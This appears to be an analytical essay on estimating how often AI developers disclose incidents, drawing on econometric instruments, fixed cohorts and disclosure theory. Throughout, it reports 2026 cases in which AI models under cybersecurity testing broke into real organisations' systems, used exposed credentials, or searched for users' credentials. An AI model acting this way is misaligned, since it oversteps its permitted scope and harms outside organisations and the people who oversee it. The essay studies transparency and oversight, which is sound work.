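A law's start date is the obvious candidate instrument, but the start date of California's SB 53 is a weak one because the Act's narrow and confidential reporting duty gave developers little new reason to publish. An analyst using it would compare disclosures before and after 1 January 2026, when the Act took effect, according to the blog jitendra.co.

A law that required publication would be a more relevant instrument, but it could still violate the exclusion restriction. A developer that must publish its failures has a stronger reason to prevent them. Legislators also tend to act when incidents are becoming more frequent or more alarming, so the law's start date may coincide with a change in the incidents themselves. And because developers know the date in advance, they could run their riskiest tests before it.

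Differences in reporting rules between jurisdictions avoid the timing problem, but the largest developers operate in many jurisdictions, and news published in one reaches the others. A single company's incidents therefore all fall under nearly the same rules. The rules vary more between companies based in different countries, but those companies also differ in their models, customers and test procedures, which affect how many incidents they have.

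An analyst could try to remove such differences with difference-in-differences, which compares changes in disclosures. If disclosures rose by 50 at a developer covered by a new law and by 10 at one outside it, the analyst would attribute the extra 40 to the law. The method assumes that disclosures at both developers would have followed parallel trends without the law, an assumption Manski calls questionable. If either developer released a much more capable model in the meantime, the trends would probably diverge.

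A better comparison would be between users of the same model in two countries, only one of which required developers to publish reports of harm to its residents. The exclusion restriction would be plausible because the model would be the same and the analyst could adjust for how much people used it. But the instrument would fail the relevance condition in 2026, since existing reporting duties do not require publication.

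A stock market listing generally obliges a company to tell investors about events that could move its share price, but few AI incidents are big enough to do that at a very large company. Google's parent company is listed, yet according to the programmer Simon Willison, Google knew in July 2026 that one of its models had hacked into outside systems during tests and did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said it did not think the hacks warranted public disclosure. The exclusion restriction is also doubtful, because companies choose when to list, often while they are growing fast, and faster growth means more use of their systems and more chances for something to go wrong.

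Crowded news days, by contrast, make exclusion very plausible but may have little effect on the reporting rate. An earthquake or an election has nothing to do with how often AI agents misbehave, so exclusion is likely to hold as long as the competing news is not about AI. A developer might prefer to publish bad news when journalists are busy, but this mainly affects when it publishes. If it would have published the incident a week later anyway, the crowded day has no effect on a reporting rate that allows months for publication.

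Whistleblower protection could affect a company's decision to disclose, because a company that expects an employee to reveal an incident has a reason to publish it first. Employees' own revelations do not count towards the reporting rate, so the instrument is relevant only if companies respond to the threat of them. It may violate the exclusion restriction, because employees who can speak safely may also report hazards earlier and so prevent incidents. New protection also usually starts on the same date for every developer in a jurisdiction, so it has the same problems as a law's start date.

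McGovern and colleagues describe a randomised incentive as the ideal instrument, because randomisation guarantees that it is related to the outcome only through participation. A regulator could create one for AI incidents by drawing past days at random and granting developers immunity from fines for any incident on those days that they published. The draw could not affect the incidents because it would come after them. If the regulator drew half of all days, the drawn and undrawn days would have about the same number of serious incidents, and the upper limit would hold without a register. No regulator is known to have tried this.

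### A rival's disclosure

One candidate instrument is a disclosure by another company. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the breach of Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic began a review of its own tests. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A similar incident at Meta became public a week later, in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure made others more likely. The effect was not uniform, since Google said nothing until a newspaper called.

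The exclusion restriction could fail if rivals' incidents have a common cause. According to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment Configuration and Evidence* (2026), the Meta incident arose from the same test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed. An outside firm, Irregular, ran the environments for both companies. A disclosure by Anthropic therefore predicts both that Meta had an incident and that Meta would disclose one, which makes it a poor instrument for Meta's disclosure.

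OpenAI's disclosure is a better instrument for Anthropic's disclosure. EDRM reports that the Hugging Face breach began in an OpenAI test environment and did not involve Irregular. The timing of OpenAI's disclosure also had an outside cause. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had announced five days earlier that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was. There is no sign that the timing depended on how many incidents Anthropic had had.

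The argument applies only to incidents that happened before the announcement. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, after it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. OpenAI said it was expanding its monitoring of internal agents and slowing research, according to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Both companies' steps would change the number of later incidents, so a comparison of incidents from the first and second halves of 2026 would violate the exclusion restriction.

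### Why a fixed cohort is safer than a comparison over time

Even without such reactions, AI developers replace their models too quickly for comparisons between years to be reliable. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic recreated one of the tests as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If rates of real incidents differed that much between models, replacing a model could change the number of incidents as much as a new law changes the number of disclosures.

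The upper limit becomes less informative if incidents fall in the strict year, and it can become false if they rise. If the number of serious incidents in the example fell from 400 to 200 in the strict year and the developer disclosed 160 of them, the calculated limit on the voluntary rate would be 80/160, or 50%. This is still true, since the real rate was 20%, but it is much less informative than 25%. If the number instead rose to 800 and the developer disclosed 640, the calculated limit would be 80/640, or 12.5%, which is false. Incidents could easily rise as agents become more capable and gain more access to outside systems, so an analyst who ignored the change could accuse a developer of concealing more than it did.

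A fixed cohort of past incidents removes the problem. The analyst chooses a period that has ended, such as the first half of 2026, and counts how many of its serious incidents the developer had published by a certain date. Some event then increases the pressure to disclose, and the analyst counts again. No law or rival can change how many incidents had already happened. If A serious incidents were public through the developer at the first count, and B are known from any source at the second, then

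reporting rate at the first count ≤ A / B.

In the example, suppose the 320 serious incidents had all come from one cohort, with 80 published voluntarily and 240 more after a rival's disclosure. The limit is again 80/320, or 25%, but it no longer depends on comparing years, and it doesn't matter why the other 240 came to light. Each further discovery increases B, so the limit can only fall as investigations continue. They often do continue. For example, OpenAI has reported that its review of the Hugging Face breach found further cases in which its models used exposed credentials on other services.

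The closest parallel in survey research is *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024), which treats repeated requests to the same people as an instrument. Each request brings in some people who ignored the previous one, and dividing the change in the total of the answers by the change in the response rate gives those people's average answer. In the cohort version of the example, the same division gives 240/480, so half of the incidents that emerged only under pressure were serious. An analyst needs a further assumption, such as the one Zhang and colleagues make, to say anything about incidents that never emerged.

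Harris and colleagues tested their method on a synthetic version of a Norwegian survey for which administrative records gave the true averages. Their 95% intervals contained the true average for five of six variables, while the respondents' simple averages differed significantly from the true ones for all six. Harris and colleagues also prove that the requests need not be random if people's answers do not depend on when they give them. If the answers drift over time, even random requests are not enough.

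The severity labels given to AI incidents could change over time. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its earlier claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. An analyst who counted only alignment failures as serious would have classified the same events differently in July and September. A definition based on facts that do not change, such as unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, avoids this problem.

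### Anthropic's incidents as a cohort

Anthropic's record is the clearest application of the cohort argument so far. Anthropic's first review missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found in August and disclosed in September (KSL, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*). The other three incidents dated from April or later. The cohort therefore consists of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations before 21 July 2026. It excludes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude.

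Anthropic had published none of the four incidents before OpenAI's disclosure, so A is 0 and B is 4. The upper limit on Anthropic's reporting rate for this kind of incident, as of 20 July, is 0/4, or 0%. A rate cannot be negative, so the exact rate is also 0%. Finding more such incidents would not change it unless Anthropic had published one of them before that date.

But this rate combines detection with disclosure. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the faulty internet access until the review, and the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. If so, the rate was zero because the chance of detection was zero, and the incidents provide no evidence about whether Anthropic would have published them voluntarily if it had known. Anthropic identified the first three on 24 July and published them within six days. OpenAI's disclosure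 worked as an instrument mainly by prompting Anthropic to look for incidents.

Google's case is different because the company knew about its three hacks, which Willison dates to May, and chose not to disclose them, even though several rivals' cases were receiving wide attention then or soon afterwards.

Four incidents are also too few to support a general estimate for Anthropic. A developer that published each incident with a probability of 50%, independently of the others, would publish none out of four about one time in 16. The four incidents were not independent, because they all occurred in environments built by the same contractor, with the same kind of misconfiguration, and Anthropic overlooked them for the same reason. They may provide little more information than one case about how often Anthropic detects and publishes incidents in general.

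The cohort would be far more useful if it recorded when the developer detected each incident. An analyst could then include only incidents the developer knew about before a rival's disclosure, and the upper limit would apply only to the choice to disclose.

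## Why a developer's strategic choice tends to break the exclusion restriction

Even an analyst who knew which incidents a developer had detected would still need to know how it chose which of them to publish. A shadow variable is valid only if that choice ignores it once severity is fixed. The economic theory of disclosure gives a reason to expect otherwise. The argument has four premises:

1. The developer publishes an incident only if it expects to look better than it would by staying silent.
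2. Outsiders cannot work out from its silence exactly what it is hiding.
3. How bad silence looks depends on what outsiders already know.
4. A variable that predicts severity is among the things outsiders know, or among the things the developer itself relies on.

If all four are true, the variable affects disclosure at equal severity, and the exclusion restriction fails.

### Why silence does not give everything away

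In a simple model, each episode has a score from 0 to 1 for how well it reflects on the developer, and all scores are equally likely. An agent that wiped a customer's database might score close to 0, and a fault that safeguards caught at once might score close to 1. The developer can publish the score or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Outsiders judge the developer by the average score they expect given what they have seen.

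Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that almost nothing should stay hidden in such a situation. Suppose outsiders know that an episode happened and that the developer knows its score. If they took silence to mean an average score of 0.5, every developer with a higher score would publish. Only scores below 0.5 would then remain hidden, so outsiders would lower their guess to 0.25, and developers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. This would continue until only the worst possible score stayed hidden. The reporting rate would then be 100%, so estimating it would not require a shadow variable.

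Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) explained why firms nevertheless keep secrets. A firm sometimes has nothing to report, and it cannot prove this. Suppose the developer finds out what happened in only half of all episodes. When it is silent, outsiders must allow for both possibilities. It may know nothing, in which case the expected score is 0.5, or it may be hiding a score below some threshold t, in which case the expected score is t/2. A developer whose score is exactly t gains nothing either way, so t must equal the average score that outsiders infer from silence:

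t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5t).

This simplifies to t² + 2t = 1, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The developer publishes the episodes it knows about that score above 0.414 and withholds the rest, which outsiders can't distinguish from episodes the developer doesn't know about.

The threshold falls as outsiders become more certain that the developer is informed. It is 0.333 if the developer finds out about 75% of episodes and 0.091 if it finds out about 99%. For AI incidents this uncertainty is large, because outsiders usually do not know whether anything happened, let alone whether the developer detected it.

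Verrecchia (1983) gave another explanation, which is that disclosure itself can be harmful to whoever discloses. A published incident may reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Suppose the developer always knows the score, but publishing lowers its payoff by 0.1. It is then indifferent between publishing and staying silent when t − 0.1 = t/2, so the threshold is 0.2. Outsiders know that a silent developer's score is below 0.2, but not how far below.

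The second premise therefore seems safe to assume for AI. Before Reuters reported the German wiki incident, for example, outsiders drew no conclusion from OpenAI's silence because they had no reason to suspect anything.

### A public clue moves the threshold

Now suppose that every episode also carries a public mark. Episodes with a low mark have scores anywhere from 0 to 1, as before, but those with a high mark score no more than 0.5. The developer still has a 50% chance of finding out what happened. The threshold remains 0.414 for low marks but falls to 0.207 for high marks, where every quantity in the calculation is half as large.

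An episode with a score of 0.3 is equally severe whether its mark is low or high. If the mark is low, outsiders who see no report will expect something better than 0.3, so the developer hides the episode. If the mark is high, they will expect something worse than 0.3, so the developer improves its standing by publishing. Because the mark predicts severity, as a shadow variable must, it changes the disclosure choice at equal severity, which violates the exclusion restriction.

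The effect on an estimate can be severe. Suppose there are 500 episodes of each kind, and call a score below 0.4 serious. The developer's thresholds then produce these numbers:

| | High mark | Low mark | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Serious | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Serious, disclosed | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Minor, disclosed | 50 | 146 | 196 |

The developer actually discloses 16% of serious episodes (96 of 600) and 49% of minor ones. But it publishes 146 of the 500 episodes in each group, because the threshold moved with the range of scores. Under the shadow variable method, equal disclosure rates in the two groups imply that severity does not affect disclosure, so the estimated reporting rate is 29% for both serious and minor episodes. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the developer was not hiding its worst episodes, although it had hidden every serious one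 with a low mark.

This result depends on why the developer stays silent. In the cost model, the threshold depends only on the episodes bad enough to hide. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 whether scores range from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 0.5, so this mark would leave disclosure unchanged and the exclusion restriction would hold. A mark that ruled out the lowest scores would still break the restriction. If scores ranged from 0.1 to 1, the threshold would rise to 0.3, and the developer would hide an episode scoring 0.25 that it would otherwise publish.

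The restriction also holds if the developer never sees the mark and cannot predict it, provided that it judges severity accurately. It holds too if the developer sees the mark but is sure that outsiders never will, because the mark then cannot affect how they judge the developer's silence. A useful shadow variable for a strategic developer is therefore likely to be one that stays confidential until after the developer decides whether to report, such as the regulator's unpublished alarm marks in the original example.

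### Whether firms behave this way

A developer might follow a fixed rule instead of weighing each case. If it published every incident above a certain severity, or chose at random among incidents of equal severity, no clue could affect its choice given an incident's severity. OpenAI's disclosure framework of September 2026 is only a step towards such a rule.

Studies of financial disclosure differ on how common strategic behaviour is. In an early version of a study of managers' earnings guidance to investors, Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic rejected strategic reporting for between a third and two-thirds of the firms in their sample. Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022) found that 80% of firms manage information strategically, using a model in which managers build reputations over time. Both results depend on a model of what strategic behaviour looks like.

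Cyberattacks are a closer parallel to AI incidents, because outsiders rarely discover them independently. Amir, Levi and Livne studied attacks on publicly traded companies between 2010 and 2015 (summarised in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company immediately disclosed an attack, compared with 3.56% when outsiders discovered one that the company had withheld. Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack, but the withheld attacks were also more severe according to companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of records stolen.

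The researchers estimate from the two price reactions that managers disclose an attack once investors see about a 40% chance that one has occurred. If that is right, a company may disclose an attack that investors suspect and hide an equally damaging one that they don't suspect. Any variable that affects investors' suspicions would then violate the exclusion restriction. However, the researchers inferred the 40% from share prices, and nobody measured what investors suspected. The study also could not include attacks that never came to light.

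*Disclosure Dynamics and Investor Learning* reaches a similar conclusion about earnings forecasts. It estimates that about 24% of firms would have made a different disclosure decision if investors had already known how profitable the firms were on average. Investors' beliefs therefore appear to matter for a substantial minority of firms.

AI developers may respond less precisely than these models assume. A listed company can watch its share price react within minutes, whereas a developer must guess how regulators, customers and journalists will interpret its silence. The exclusion restriction still fails whenever a public clue makes the developer even somewhat more or less likely to publish an incident of a given severity.

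### When outsiders may find the incident themselves

The threshold also depends on who else might reveal the incident. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020), in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, add a third party to Dye's model. Their main example is a financial analyst, but they note that news media, competitors or regulators would have the same effect.

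What matters is whether the third party tends to discover things the firm already knows. The relevant quantity is

m = (1 − g_U) / (1 − g_I),

where g_I is the chance that the third party reveals an episode the firm knows about, and g_U is the chance that it reveals one the firm does not know about. If m is above 1, outside discovery makes the firm disclose less than it would without a third party. If m is below 1, the firm discloses more.

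In the example with scores from 0 to 1, the threshold becomes √(m² + m) − m. Three cases show how it moves:

| What outsiders reveal | m | Threshold | Share of known episodes the developer would publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.414 | 59% |
| Half of the episodes the developer knows about, through leaks | 2 | 0.449 | 55% |
| Half of the episodes the developer does not know about | 0.5 | 0.366 | 63% |

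Leaks make a developer more secretive. If employees often leak what the company knows, the absence of a leak suggests that the company knows nothing. Outsiders therefore judge silence more kindly, which gives the developer more reason to stay silent. The opposite happens when outsiders tend to find episodes the developer has missed, because an episode that remains unreported is then more likely to be one the developer is hiding.

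Frenkel and colleagues prove that more outside discovery always improves public information overall, even when the firm discloses less. The reporting rate can still fall, because it counts only what the developer publishes. A regulator that used the rate as its only measure of transparency could mistake an improvement in public knowledge for a decline.

Outside discovery creates a problem for the exclusion restriction even if a variable tells outsiders nothing about severity. For instance, the number of outside organisations an incident affects may predict both its severity and its chance of being discovered. An incident with a score of 0.43 would be public in the first row of the table and hidden in the second, although its severity is the same.

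There is evidence that firms adjust what they disclose in response to outside information. When brokerage firms merged or closed, some companies lost the analysts who had followed them, for reasons unrelated to the companies. *Shaping Liquidity* (Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues, 2013) used these losses to show that firms respond by voluntarily disclosing more than the rules require. This evidence is stronger than an estimate that relies on a disclosure model, because the change came from outside the firms. But it concerns earnings guidance, and a manager may be more willing to fill a gap in financial news than to publish a safety failure.

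One possible solution is to penalize silence. Marinovic and Varas (2016), who study disclosure under the threat of litigation, cite Toyota, which paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into how it had handled cases of unintended acceleration. A penalty large enough to force disclosure of every incident would remove the problem. Frenkel and colleagues consider a cost that rises with investors' belief that the manager is hiding something, and find that it increases disclosure but cannot produce full disclosure. This cost also makes the manager's choice depend directly on what investors believe, so it does not restore the exclusion restriction.

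The developer's choice may not follow a threshold. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) studies managers who must decide whether to disclose before they see the news, which may be false. If the news is more likely to be accurate when the manager is informed, there is no equilibrium in which the manager follows a rule without randomness. An analyst could not then describe disclosure with a single threshold for each value of the public clue.

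### When the decision-maker relies on the clue itself

The exclusion restriction can fail because of outsiders' beliefs, but also because the person who decides whether to report may use the shadow variable as evidence of severity. Bücker proves a strong result about this for lenders, who must decide whom to accept before they know who will repay. Analysts who study credit have missing data because they see repayment only for accepted applicants.

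In the proof, the lender has recorded characteristics for each applicant and chooses the available scoring rule that best predicts repayment. An applicant's chance of acceptance rises strictly with the score, and anything else that influences acceptance is unrelated to the characteristics and to repayment. Under these conditions, a characteristic that satisfies the exclusion restriction cannot improve the lender's predictions.

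Applicants' characteristics affect acceptance only through the score. The lender chose the best available rule, so if using a characteristic improves predictions of repayment, the score depends on it. The chance of acceptance then changes with that characteristic, even among applicants with the same repayment outcome and the same other characteristics. The exclusion restriction forbids this, so the characteristic cannot be a valid shadow variable.

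Bücker identifies three ways around this result:

- **The scoring rule may be too simple.** If repayment depends on the square of a characteristic but the lender can only use straight-line relationships, the squared value can predict repayment without affecting acceptance.
- **The lender may predict something else.** A score designed to predict default within one year may ignore a characteristic that matters for default over five.
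- **The lender may have learned from a different population.** Its rule may then overlook something that matters among current applicants.

Manual exceptions to the scoring rule do not help satisfy the exclusion restriction, because they give characteristics another way to affect the decision. Missing only part of a characteristic's effect is not enough either. In Bücker's simulation, half of the effect was moved into a form the scorecard could not represent. The part it could still represent was about as strongly related to acceptance as before, relative to its value for predicting repayment. Only the part it could not represent was almost perfectly excluded.

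Bücker looked for usable shadow variables in two credit datasets. In the smaller one, a German bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants with the help of a scorecard based on 13 characteristics. In an earlier analysis, Bücker and co-authors had chosen the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable because it was the least significant predictor of acceptance. But it had almost no relation to repayment either, scoring 0.33 on a relevance test with a conventional minimum of 10.

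The four characteristics with no significant link to acceptance all scored 3 or less for relevance. Only the credit bureau score, at 16.8, passed the minimum for relevance, but it was also the third strongest predictor of acceptance among the 13. Searching for variables that seem unrelated to the decision had therefore favoured variables with low relevance.

The larger dataset covers about 1.84 million applications to the online lender Lending Club in 2014, of which 223,102 received funding. All six recorded characteristics predicted the funding decision, and the credit score was about five times as strongly related to that decision as to repayment. No funded applicant had a score below 662, while 66% of declined applicants did. When Bücker's screen used a straight-line relationship instead of allowing for this cut-off, the score appeared almost equally related to funding and repayment. A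 developer that escalates incidents above a fixed triage score could produce the same misleading result.

These screens are weaker evidence than they appear. Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the screens can show that a characteristic predicts acceptance, but not that it does so among equally creditworthy applicants. A valid shadow variable also predicts acceptance, through its relation to repayment. Bücker confirmed this in a simulation where the exclusion restriction held by construction. The apparent violation still scored 157, whereas an irrelevant variable would score around 0.45. The bank built its scorecard from these characteristics, which is a better reason to distrust them.

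The proof also assumes that the decision-maker cannot observe the outcome, as when a lender cannot see whether an applicant will repay. This does not fit many AI incidents, because a developer that has investigated an incident knows roughly how severe it was. The developer doesn't need indirect evidence of severity, so a variable could predict severity very well and still play no part in the developer's judgement. In this respect, shadow variables are more promising for studying developers than lenders.

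Under Bücker's conditions, a lender's data are missing at random for an analyst who has every characteristic the lender used, so that analyst would not need a shadow variable. The warning matters most when the lender also saw something the analyst cannot see. When a developer knows an incident's severity, the data are missing not at random.

But developers often have to decide before they are sure. Anthropic revised its account of its own incidents between July and September 2026, and OpenAI's framework allows only six business days for cases that are ready for disclosure. A team working at that speed resembles a lender, because it estimates severity from logs and early reports. Any feature it uses for the estimate can affect disclosure even when true severity is the same. In the extreme case, the earlier example, the developer ignored severity and followed only the alarm marks, and the method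 gave 20% instead of the true 34%.

A mark that the developer never sees can fail for the same reason. Suppose the regulator's tool and the developer's own monitor both overrate the severity of incidents that produce very long logs. Among incidents of equal true severity, those with a high mark will then tend to be the ones the developer also considers serious, so the mark predicts the developer's mistakes.

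### How a broken restriction distorts the running example

In the register of 1,000 incidents, 300 serious and 200 minor ones have a high mark, and 100 serious and 400 minor ones have a low mark. The developer originally disclosed 20% of serious incidents and half of minor ones, whatever their mark. Suppose instead that the marks are public and the developer discloses 30% of serious incidents with a high mark, while its other disclosure rates stay the same. It now publishes 90 serious incidents with a high mark and 20 with a low one, so the true reporting rate for serious incidents is 110/400, or 27.5%.

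The equations for the number of incidents that each published one represents become

90a + 100b = 500 and
20a + 200b = 500.

The solution is a = 3.125 and b = 2.19. The estimated reporting rate is 1/3.125, or 32%, and the estimated number of serious incidents is 344 instead of 400. Both a and b are above 1, so the only check available with two marks and two levels of severity does not reveal anything wrong.

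The error grows with the difference in treatment. In the table below, the developer still discloses 20% of serious incidents with a low mark and half of all minor incidents:

| Share of high-mark serious incidents disclosed | True reporting rate | Estimated reporting rate | Estimated share of minor incidents disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 8% | 80% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 32% | 46% |
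| 40% | 35% | 44% | 44% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 56% | 43% |

In the fourth row, severity appears to have no effect on disclosure. In the last row, the developer appears to favour publishing serious incidents, although it actually favours minor ones. The data would refute the restriction only if the developer disclosed fewer than about 9% or more than about 87% of the serious incidents with a high mark.

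The restriction can fail even if the developer isn't strategic, because it must hold for detection as well as for the choice to disclose. If the developer detected 90% of serious incidents with a high mark but only 60% of those with a low mark, and published a third of those it detected, it would again disclose 30% and 20%. A tool that flags conspicuous incidents could easily violate the restriction in this way, since the developer is also more likely to notice those incidents.

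### Modelling the choice instead

If the developer's choice is strategic, an analyst can try to model the strategy rather than assume that some variable is not involved in it. Economists call this structural estimation. They write down the decision problem a manager faces, derive from it what the data should look like, and find the parameter values that fit best.

The most relevant application is to managers' annual forecasts of their companies' earnings. In *How Often Do Managers Withhold Information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020) estimate that managers face a disclosure friction 35% of the time, which in their model means that they have no information to disclose. They also estimate that informed managers withhold their information 17% of the time, and that silent managers have information 24% of the time.

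These three figures are consistent. In 100 periods, managers would be uninformed in 35 and informed in 65. They would withhold information in 17% of those 65, or about 11. They would be silent in 46 periods (35 plus 11), and 11 is 24% of 46. The equivalent of the reporting rate is 83%, the share of informed periods in which managers disclose, but an outsider who sees silence should put the chance of a hidden forecast at only about one in four. The study also estimates that managers' concern for the share price reduces withholding by a third, because investors grow sceptical when a forecast is missing.

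Marinovic's (2020) lecture slides, *Estimating Disclosure Models*, give a simpler version of the method that shows where such numbers come from. Marinovic assumes that the manager's information follows a normal distribution. Each possible chance of being uninformed then implies a disclosure threshold, as in the calculation that gave 0.414, and therefore a frequency of silence. The analyst observes how often the manager is silent and works backwards to the chance of being uninformed and the amount of withholding. The calculation needs no shadow variable, instrument or later revelation of the truth.

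The estimate is correct only if the assumed distribution and model of behaviour are correct. If managers are silent in 46% of periods, the simple version of the model implies that they are withholding information in about 47% of those silent periods, roughly twice the published 24%. With the same rate of silence, a uniform distribution would raise this figure to 54%, while an exponential distribution of losses, in which small losses are common and large ones rare, would lower it to about 33%.

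The choice of behavioural model also matters. Firms that disclose in one period tend to disclose in the next, which the simple version cannot explain. Marinovic therefore describes a model in which a manager who discloses today reveals that he or she is informed, which makes investors more suspicious of silence tomorrow. An AI developer could face a similar problem, because publishing an incident shows that its monitoring works. Bertomeu and colleagues also model behaviour over time and find that firms conceal information about 40% of the time. The earlier study also used forecasts by American companies, but it found concealment in only 17% of informed periods, or 11% of all periods.

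A company that makes no earnings forecast still publishes its actual earnings a few months later, in audited accounts. Researchers can compare those results with the forecasts to learn what sort of news managers received, including in periods when they stayed silent. Outsiders have no equivalent record of what an AI developer knew in a month when it published nothing.

Silence is also easy to count when a forecast could be made every year. For AI incidents, an analyst would have to decide what counts as an opportunity to disclose. If the analyst treated each month as a period and recorded whether the developer published a serious incident, the standard model would not distinguish among months with no incident, one undetected incident or several that the developer hid. OpenAI's publication of six incidents on one day would count as a single disclosure.

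The same obstacle affects the method in *A Simple Structural Estimator of Disclosure Costs* (Cheynel and Liu, 2019), which estimates the disclosure cost that keeps some firms silent, using only the minimum, average and frequency of disclosures. In the earlier example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, the lowest published score would be 0.2, the average published score 0.6 and the frequency 80%. Since the average over all episodes is 0.5, the unpublished 20% must average 0.1, and the cost is the difference between 0.2 and 0.1. An analyst with only published incidents would know neither the frequency nor the overall average.

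*A Primer on Structural Estimation in Accounting Research*, by Bertomeu, Liang and Marinovic (2022), advises researchers to begin with the data, because the information in the data limits what a model can identify. It also warns that testing a structural model means jointly testing the economic theory and technical assumptions such as functional forms. An analyst could fit a disclosure model to the incidents of 2026 and obtain a reporting rate, but would have no later record to check it against. If investigators determined what happened in even a sample of the months when a developer reported no incidents, the analyst could check the model against that sample, much as forecasts can be checked against audited earnings.

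## Candidate shadow variables for AI incidents

An analyst with a valid shadow variable would not need a model of the developer's strategy. Such variables are hard to find in any field, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025), which recommends a sensitivity analysis when the analyst cannot fully defend the choice. For AI incidents, a candidate has to pass four questions:

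1. Does anyone record it for undisclosed incidents as well as disclosed ones?
2. Does it predict severity?
3. Is it irrelevant to disclosure once severity is known?
4. Was it hidden from the public when the developer decided?

What the public knows matters because a visible clue to an incident's severity can itself affect whether the developer reports it. The candidate must also vary between incidents, since each of its values provides one equation.

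### Misbehaviour rates and capability scores

A system card describes a model's tests, abilities and known faults, and is written by the model's developer. If a card reports how often the model misbehaved in tests, an analyst could attach that rate to every later incident involving the model. The developer published the rate before these incidents, so it cannot have chosen the figure to suit its later decisions about whether to report them.

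But the rate is a property of the model, so all incidents involving the same model would have the same value. Differences between models would also reflect differences in their users, safeguards and monitoring. And a high rate suggests that a model will cause more incidents, but not necessarily more serious ones.

System cards gave little warning of how serious Anthropic's incidents would be. Anthropic says earlier cards described milder forms of the same faults. For example, Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a business test, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. But the tests before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as in the four break-ins. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

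Publishing a fault in the card can also directly affect whether the developer discloses a new incident, even among incidents of equal severity. The developer can present the incident as a worse case of a known problem, as Anthropic did in September, which may make publication easier. It could also make publication harder, because critics can ask why the developer released the model despite the fault.

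Capability scores have similar problems. They are often public. For example, the Mythos 5 system card included two benchmarks of a model's ability to find new software vulnerabilities. A more capable model can in principle do more damage. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas the Claude models used an open connection and basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

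Within Anthropic's own incidents, however, capability did not predict severity well. Of the three models in the July report, the oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, had what Anthropic then called the most serious impact: it gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 and an internal research model were about equally capable, but only the research model stopped on its own after identifying its target as real. Three cases are too few to rule out a relationship between capability and severity. The exclusion restriction is also doubtful, because a developer has more reason to protect its newest model's reputation than that of one it is about to retire.

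### Usage, computing power and accidents of circumstance

Developers know how long each agent ran and how much computing power it used, but outsiders usually do not. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power as commercially sensitive. Some evaluators see part of this record. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes in its *Progress Report* (2026) how it obtained non-public information about the internal use of models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

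A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to do harm. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. But if runs this long are normal in such exercises, run length would not separate serious incidents from minor ones. A model's total usage is even less useful, since it mainly predicts how many incidents occur rather than how serious they are.

The secrecy that helps with the fourth question is a problem for the third. If a full account of an incident would reveal commercially sensitive facts about computing power, the developer has a reason to withhold it that is unrelated to severity. Long runs may also take longer to investigate and involve more staff, which could affect both the developer's decision to disclose and the risk of a leak.

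Accidental details of the test setup look more promising, because the developer chooses a test environment or contractor before anything goes wrong. In one of Anthropic's exercises, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target and attacked the real company. A coincidence like this can turn a failed exercise into a serious incident, and no one planned it with disclosure in mind.

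The test environment also seems to predict severity. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in environments built by one contractor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models also exploited misconfigurations in the company's internal test environments, but without compromising any outside system. In August, METR (2026) said an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

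But the environment also affects detection. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward, and it says that third-party evaluations had been the main gap in its security work. An incident in a contractor's environment was therefore less likely to be detected than an equally severe one elsewhere. Even if the analyst counted only detected incidents, the environment could affect disclosure by giving the developer an excuse. In July, Anthropic could blame operations more than alignment, largely because its prompt had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. A developer without such an excuse might have been less willing to publish.

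### Harm recorded by the affected third party

An organisation harmed by an AI system can measure the damage itself. It may know how many records an intruder read, how long its service was down and what the repairs cost. These facts predict severity well, and the victim has no stake in the developer's reporting rate.

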